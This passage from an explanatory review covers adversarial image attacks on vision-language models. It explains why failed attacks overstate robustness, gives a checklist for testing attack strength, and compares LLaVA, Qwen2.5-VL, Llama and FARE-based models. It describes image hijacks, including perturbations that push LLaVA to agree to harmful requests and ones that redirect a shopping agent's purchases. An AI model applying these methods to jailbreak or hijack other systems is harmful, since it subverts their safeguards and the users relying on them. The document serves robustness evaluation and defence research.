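It is also unclear whether the outcome depends on the language model. After the projector, "coconut" had almost the same rank for susceptible and resistant images, which fits the researchers' account. But the researchers separated these groups by the loss of an attack on the encoder alone, so the groups already differed before the language model was involved. The final ranks are also too low to explain the output directly. Even for images where the model eventually wrote "coconut", the word ranked 15,224th on average at the last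 layer, so the ranks can't have been measured at the step where the model wrote it.

The researchers acknowledge that their layer measurements are correlations and that they could not run the planned causal test, which would have replaced internal values during a run. A simple classifier trained to separate susceptible from resistant images using the vectors after the projector scored 0.858, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They warn that this result may be partly circular, since the loss that defines the groups comes from the same representation. They also tested only one model and one target, and don't claim that the results apply more widely.

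A discrepancy in the token counts also suggests that the measurement code needs checking. The paper states that the model receives 256 visual tokens per image, but later refers to measurements at "all 56 visual token positions". This could be a misprint, or the researchers may have measured different inputs from those they attacked.

### Longer targets

Arokiaraj and colleagues cite *Image Hijacks*, by Bailey and colleagues, as having earlier observed the same gap on LLaVA and claimed that it widens as the target gets longer. Bailey and colleagues do not report this. They did not vary the length of a fixed target or compare teacher-forced loss with free output at different lengths.

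The closest result in Bailey and colleagues' paper comes from an attack designed to make LLaVA copy the user's message into a command for sending an email. It generally succeeded less often than the fixed-sentence attack under the same limits. They suggest this is because the model had to reproduce a template exactly and also include the user's text. The target was different for every message, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of target length.

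If researchers stop every attack at the same average loss per token, longer targets will probably fail more often. At an average loss of 0.1, a 3-token target has a total loss of 0.3 and must appear under greedy decoding, while a 20-token target has a total loss of 2 and may not. This follows from averaging the loss over tokens and doesn't require any special behaviour in the language model.

### Ordinary causes of a gap

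When every target token ranks first during the attack but the text doesn't appear, something must have changed between the attack and the test. The evaluator can narrow down the cause by rerunning teacher forcing on the saved image with the exact test prompt. If every target token still ranks first, the problem is in how the software generates text. Otherwise, the image, the prompt or the numerical precision has changed.

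Sampling is a common cause. If the software samples from the model's unmodified probabilities, it produces the exact target with probability e^(−total loss). When the total loss is just below ln 2, greedy decoding always succeeds, but sampling succeeds only about half the time. For sampling to succeed 99% of the time, the total loss must be below about 0.01.

Even greedy decoding may not choose the token the model originally ranked first, because a repetition penalty makes tokens that have already appeared less likely. Zhang and colleagues used a penalty of 1.05 for Qwen2.5-VL. The usual method divides a positive logit by the penalty, so a logit of 20 falls by about 0.95, to 19.05. If that logit belonged to a repeated target token with a probability of 70%, a new token with a probability of 30% would be chosen instead, because the target's original lead was only 0.85.

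Changing the prompt can have a larger effect. The text-loss attack by Zhang and colleagues still worked fairly well when they only added an instruction to answer with the object name. When they asked for a one-sentence description instead, the model often did not present the target as the main object.

The model's software may also resize the image. *Steal the Patch Size* (2026) explains that resizing can distort the fine pixel patterns in a perturbation if the attacker optimised it for a different input size. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by saving each image at a size that Qwen3-VL accepts without further resizing.

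Mild resizing isn't always harmful. *PrivMark* (2026) measured the effect of common image changes on perturbations designed to stop LLaVA-1.5 from revealing private information:

| Change to the protected image | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| None | 72.7% |
| Resized to 0.9 times its original size | 71.2% |
| JPEG compression, quality 90 | 44.8% |
| JPEG compression, quality 50 | 23.7% |

The model refused only 2.8% of the time on unprotected images, so some of the effect survived even strong compression. An exact string would probably be more fragile than a refusal, because the model can word a refusal in many ways.

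Rounding pixels to whole brightness levels can also disrupt an attack. *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs* (2025) reports this effect when images are saved and reloaded. A larger margin κ in the loss gives some protection.

Some experiments test a different image from the one they optimised. *VisInject* (2026) lowered the loss on one image, then used another network to turn that image into noise and added the noise to ordinary photographs. A low loss on the first image therefore did not guarantee that the attack would work on the photographs, even against BLIP-2, a model used to compute that loss.

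Even when the loss is low and the target text appears, an attack can fail if that text is only a stand-in for what the attacker wants. Bailey and colleagues trained images to make LLaVA begin its answers to harmful requests with a phrase agreeing to the task, such as "Sure, here is how you do", expecting it to continue with instructions. Late in training, the model often wrote the agreement and then stopped. With no limit on the perturbation, the attack succeeded on 64% of requests, compared with 92% when the limit was 8/255. The researchers suspect that the unlimited attack had overfitted to the target text.

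## Telling a failed attack from a robust model

An attack can fail on most images either because few of them have a working perturbation within the budget or because the search missed perturbations that exist. An evaluator can't tell which from the success rate alone, and so has to test the attack as well as the model.

### Why a success proves more than a failure

A successful attack produces an image that anyone can check by measuring its largest pixel change and running the model on it. How well the optimiser was tuned doesn't affect this check. A claim of robustness covers every image within the perturbation budget. Even a small budget allows far more images than an attack can try, since a 1,000-step run visits only about a thousand of them.

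The accuracy that remains under attack is therefore only an upper limit on the model's true robustness:

true worst-case accuracy ≤ accuracy under all attacks combined ≤ accuracy under any one attack

The middle term counts an image as broken if at least one attack breaks it. Suppose a model answers correctly on 100 unperturbed images and two attacks break 60 each. Worst-case accuracy on those images is at most 40% if both attacks break the same 60, and at most 20% if together they break 80.

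A mathematical proof could set a lower limit on a model's robustness, but Carlini, Athalye and colleagues note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that proofs are often computationally intractable even for modestly sized networks. A proof also covers only the specific images it was computed for. Evaluators of VLMs with billions of parameters therefore have to rely on attacks.

### The record with image classifiers

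Failed attacks on classifiers have often been mistaken for robustness. Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, using two versions of APGD, an attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation, and a random search that uses no gradients. Of the 49 classifiers without random components, all but one were less robust than their developers had reported. Accuracy under attack was more than 10 percentage points lower than reported for 13 classifiers and more than 30 points lower for eight. The exception's developers had run PGD for 200 steps from 180 starting points.

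The new tests also changed the rankings. These are four of the 25 CIFAR10 classifiers tested at 8/255:

| Classifier | Reported accuracy under attack | Accuracy in the re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Highest reported | 68.7% | 36.5% |
| Second highest reported | 66.9% | 26.9% |
| Third highest reported | 62.5% | 59.5% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.0% | 44.0% |

The two classifiers that had seemed most robust were less robust than the much older classifier by Mądry and colleagues, and the one that had ranked third was the most robust of the 25.

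No single attack was reliable on every classifier. One classifier had 89.5% accuracy under APGD with the cross-entropy loss but 0% under APGD with the DLR loss. On another, the two APGD versions reduced accuracy to 40.0% and 32.3%, while random search reduced it to 20.4%.

Published advice did not prevent these mistakes. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examines thirteen defences with attacks designed for each one. According to Pintor and colleagues, all thirteen appeared after the 2019 guidelines, and their reported robustness was too high. Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow the guidelines could contain evaluation errors. They attribute this to the need to tune attacks separately for each defence.

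### Checks for a VLM attack

Carlini and colleagues provide a checklist of common mistakes, and Pintor and colleagues turn six types of failure into automatic tests. Pintor and colleagues recommend checking the gradients on a small sample before running the full attack, which would save a lot of computation on a VLM. The table adapts this advice and adds a test of the saved image:

| Check | Result to expect from a sound attack | Likely cause of another result |
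|---|---|---|
| Count zero gradient entries | Almost none | Saturation, a flat starting point or low precision |
| Plot loss and success against steps, then double the steps | Both curves level off, and doubling changes little | The run was too short |
| Raise the budget | Success never falls and eventually nears 100% | The search is the obstacle |
| Compare FGSM with PGD | PGD is stronger | A poor step size or a coding error |
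| Compare with transferred and gradient-free attacks | The white-box attack is stronger | The gradients are misleading |
| Vary the step size, starting point and loss | Results change little | The original settings were weak |
| Save and reload the image before scoring | The result stays the same | Rounding or resizing changed the attack |
| Attack a model known to be weak | Nearly every attack succeeds | The attack code is faulty |

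Carlini and colleagues estimate that attacks on CIFAR10 or ImageNet classifiers with perturbations of 8/255 usually converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, although one took a million. Doubling the number of steps is a quick test of convergence, but it can mislead when the target is an exact sentence. On OpenFlamingo, the targeted success rate was zero after both one step and ten. Plotting the loss could show progress that doesn't appear in the success rate.

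Raising the budget is useful because the correct result is known in advance. With a budget of half the pixel range, an attacker can turn any photograph into a uniform grey rectangle, so a classifier can do no better than guess. A VLM may still answer many questions about a grey image correctly, since "yes" is often a good guess, so evaluators should also measure accuracy on grey images. With the full pixel range, the attacker can substitute a photograph for which the original answer is wrong, and accuracy should fall well below the grey-image level.

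Carlini and colleagues recommend at least ten random starting points. They also warn against counting near-identical methods, such as the basic iterative method and PGD, as independent tests. Trying a different loss is more informative. Croce and Hein found that targeting each of nine likely wrong labels was stronger than an untargeted DLR attack on 35 of 36 photograph classifiers. The equivalent on a VLM is to target several wrong answers and count the attack as successful if the model gives any wrong answer.

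An early study of VLMs shows how the choice of loss can create apparent robustness. In *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks*, Cui, Aparcedo and colleagues (2023) used 20 or 40 steps of PGD against the image encoder alone. They reported "remarkable resilience" on ScienceQA, a set of science questions, where performance fell by only 8.1%. But they aimed the attack at a caption of the image, when aiming it at the answer to the question would have been a fairer test. In one example, an attack on the phrase "a photo of a sheep" made LLaVA wrong about the sheep but left it able to answer questions about other parts of the scene. The researchers suggest that this mismatch between the attack and the question explains part of the result.

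### LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision

In December 2025, *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* compared LLaVA-1.5-13B with Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision on 500 questions from VQAv2. The researchers ran untargeted PGD in float16, with 5 steps of about 0.5/255 at the smallest budget and 30 steps of about 16/255 at the largest. These settings allow a pixel to reach the edge of the budget. The "share lost" columns give the drop as a percentage of each model's accuracy before the attack:

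| Budget | LLaVA accuracy | Share lost | Llama accuracy | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.4% | | 42.8% | |
| 2/255 | 80.4% | 8% | 36.2% | 15% |
| 8/255 | 79.0% | 10% | 33.0% | 23% |
| 16/255 | 76.8% | 12% | 36.2% | 15% |
| 128/255 | 67.4% | 23% | 37.4% | 13% |
| 255/255 | 51.4% | 41% | 31.4% | 25% |

The last Llama result comes from a separate run in which its accuracy before the attack was 41.6%.

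The researchers conclude that Llama could be considered more robust in this setup because its accuracy fell by fewer points, especially at large budgets. But the attack fails the budget check on both models. At 255/255, LLaVA still answered more than half of the questions correctly. Llama's accuracy was higher at 128/255 (37.4%) than at 4/255 (32.4%). The sampling error is three to four points, so the rise may be partly noise, but an effective attack should have produced a large fall.

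Lenient scoring may explain a little of this. The researchers accepted an answer if it contained a reference answer or formed part of one, so "no" would match "snow". But a different test suggests the main problem was a weak attack. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, 100 steps of APGD at 8/255 lowered the smaller LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on VQAv2 from 75.5% to 26.3%, and a combination of attacks lowered it to zero.

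Llama also started from a much lower accuracy than LLaVA, so it had fewer points to lose. Its initial accuracy of 42.8% was far below the 75.2% that Meta reports, a gap the researchers attribute mainly to details such as prompt formatting and image processing. As a share of initial accuracy, Llama lost more than LLaVA at 2/255, 8/255 and 16/255. Which model appears more robust therefore depends on both the measure and the perturbation budget. The experiment shows that even a weak attack can reduce both models' accuracy, but it doesn't establish which model is more robust.

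### LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL as shopping agents

A comparison from March 2026 found a much larger gap. Paredes La Torre (2026), in *Adversarial attacks against Modern Vision-Language Models*, built a mock online shop where LLaVA-v1.5-7B or Qwen2.5-VL-7B received a request such as "buy pants", looked at screenshots and chose a product. One product image carried a perturbation of up to 16/255. Each condition had 630 trials:

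| Attack | LLaVA: correct purchases | Qwen2.5-VL: correct purchases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | 98.3% |
| Basic iterative method | 47.4% | 93.5% |
| PGD | 46.2% | 92.3% |
| CLIP feature attack | 33.1% | 84.5% |

The paper defines success as making the agent buy the attacker's chosen product, but its success rates equal 100% minus the rate of correct purchases, so they include mistakes the agent would have made anyway. PGD's reported success rate on Qwen2.5-VL is 7.7%, but it lowered correct purchases by only 6.0 points. Purchases of other wrong products seem to count as successes too. In one example, the attacker's product was a sweatshirt, but the agent was asked to buy pants and chose a golf bag.

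A white-box attack should do at least as well as an attack with less access, because an attacker with full access can use the same perturbation. PGD also fails this check on both VLMs. The CLIP feature attack was stronger, even though it used four public encoders and no other part of either VLM. This isn't surprising for LLaVA, since one of the four encoders, CLIP ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, is the one LLaVA-1.5 normally uses. Qwen2.5-VL has its own encoder, so the perturbation had to transfer, and the PGD result therefore understates that model's weakness.

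The paper gives a step size of 1/255 but no number of steps, so it is unclear whether the attacks could use the whole budget. The basic iterative method and PGD are almost the same attack, so their agreement adds little evidence. The agents saw the product inside a screenshot of the shop, but the paper describes gradients only for the product image. The browser may also have resized the image and weakened the perturbation.

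Paredes La Torre concludes that Qwen2.5-VL is significantly more robust, and the model did make fewer mistakes under these attacks, by a margin far larger than the sampling error. But the token-matching attack by Zhang and colleagues made the same model report a false object in 96.4% of images at half the budget. The ranking therefore holds for these attacks in this shop, but it isn't established for the models in general. A convincing comparison would attack both models through the whole pipeline until the success curves levelled off.

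### Models with robustly trained encoders

The best evidence of real robustness comes from VLMs whose image encoders have had adversarial training. *Robust CLIP* introduces a method called FARE, which fine-tunes a CLIP encoder so that a perturbed image has nearly the same features as the original. If φ is the new encoder and φ₀ the old one, training minimises

the maximum over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖²

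The researchers approximate the maximum with ten PGD steps. The new encoder barely changes the features of ordinary images, so the researchers can put it into LLaVA without retraining the language model. The fine-tuning takes about 0.2% as much compute as training CLIP did.

"Robust CLIP" reports targeted attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B that ran for 10,000 APGD steps, using six target texts on 25 images each. Every attack succeeded with the ordinary CLIP encoder, but none did with the FARE encoder trained at 4/255, at a perturbation size of either 2/255 or 4/255. This is much more informative than an isolated failure, because the same long attack always worked on the ordinary model. If the 150 attempts at each perturbation size were independent, zero successes would put this attack's true success rate below about 2% with 95% confidence, though a better attack could still succeed more often.

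Despite those failures, the FARE model is vulnerable to some attacks at 4/255. Untargeted attacks, run first at half and then at single precision, reduced its caption score from 102.4 to 40.9 and its VQAv2 accuracy from 68.3% to 30.5%.

Transferred attacks would not have revealed this weakness. The FARE version scored 105.3 on captions when given perturbed images computed for the ordinary LLaVA, about the same as without an attack.

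*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* shows how much a stronger test changes the results for robust encoders. Its single attack is 100 steps of APGD at half precision with one reference answer. The combined attack adds further reference answers and a second pass at single precision, as in *Robust CLIP*. The table gives average results at 8/255 for LLaVA with different encoders, using two caption datasets and four question sets:

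| Encoder | Captions, single attack | Captions, combined | Questions, single attack | Questions, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 5.1 | 1.1 | 12.5% | 0% |
| ViT-B/16, trained on ImageNet | 20.3 | 7.3 | 19.1% | 10.1% |
| FARE | 39.0 | 13.0 | 25.9% | 14.2% |
| AdvXL-H | 54.7 | 32.9 | 25.8% | 21.3% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 64.1 | 41.6 | 32.5% | 25.9% |

AdvXL-H and AdvXLCLIP-L were adversarially trained on huge collections of images with text, whereas ViT-B/16 was adversarially trained only on ImageNet's labelled photographs. The models rank in the same order on captioning under both attacks. On question answering, FARE and AdvXL-H are almost tied under the single attack but seven points apart under the combined one. The combined attack changes both the reference answers and the precision, so the table can't show which change matters more.

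AdvXLCLIP-L ranks first in every column, and it scores 96.1 on captions without an attack, close to ordinary CLIP's 100.3. Its lead over FARE is the best-supported ranking here because it holds on both tasks and under both attacks. The scores are still upper limits, since longer runs or other losses might lower them.

Testing at larger budgets also exposes limits that a test at 4/255 can miss. In the same study's 10,000-step targeted attacks, FARE gave partial resistance at smaller budgets, but most attacks on it succeeded at 8/255, while AdvXLCLIP-L still suppressed them. This version of FARE had been retrained for larger images, so its results may not exactly match those in *Robust CLIP*.

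The study also tested adding random noise to each image before the model processes it, a defence that needs no robust encoder. This raised the ordinary LLaVA's performance under attack from near zero to a level comparable with the robust models. The improvement remained when the attacker averaged the loss over many noisy copies of the image. But the researchers say this protection does not extend to attackers with full knowledge who adapt to the defence, so they recommend noise only against attackers who don't know about it. Carlini and colleagues suggest holding the random noise fixed and repeating the attack. If the attack still fails on a model known to be weak without noise, the attack is probably faulty.

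### Models with closed weights

Outsiders can run these white-box tests only on open-weight models. For a closed model, they can transfer perturbations from public models or estimate gradients from its answers. Success with such an attack proves a weakness, but failure is even less informative than a failed white-box attack, as the transferred images showed for the FARE version of LLaVA. Only the developer, or someone the developer gives access to the weights, can check a closed model for a similar hidden weakness.
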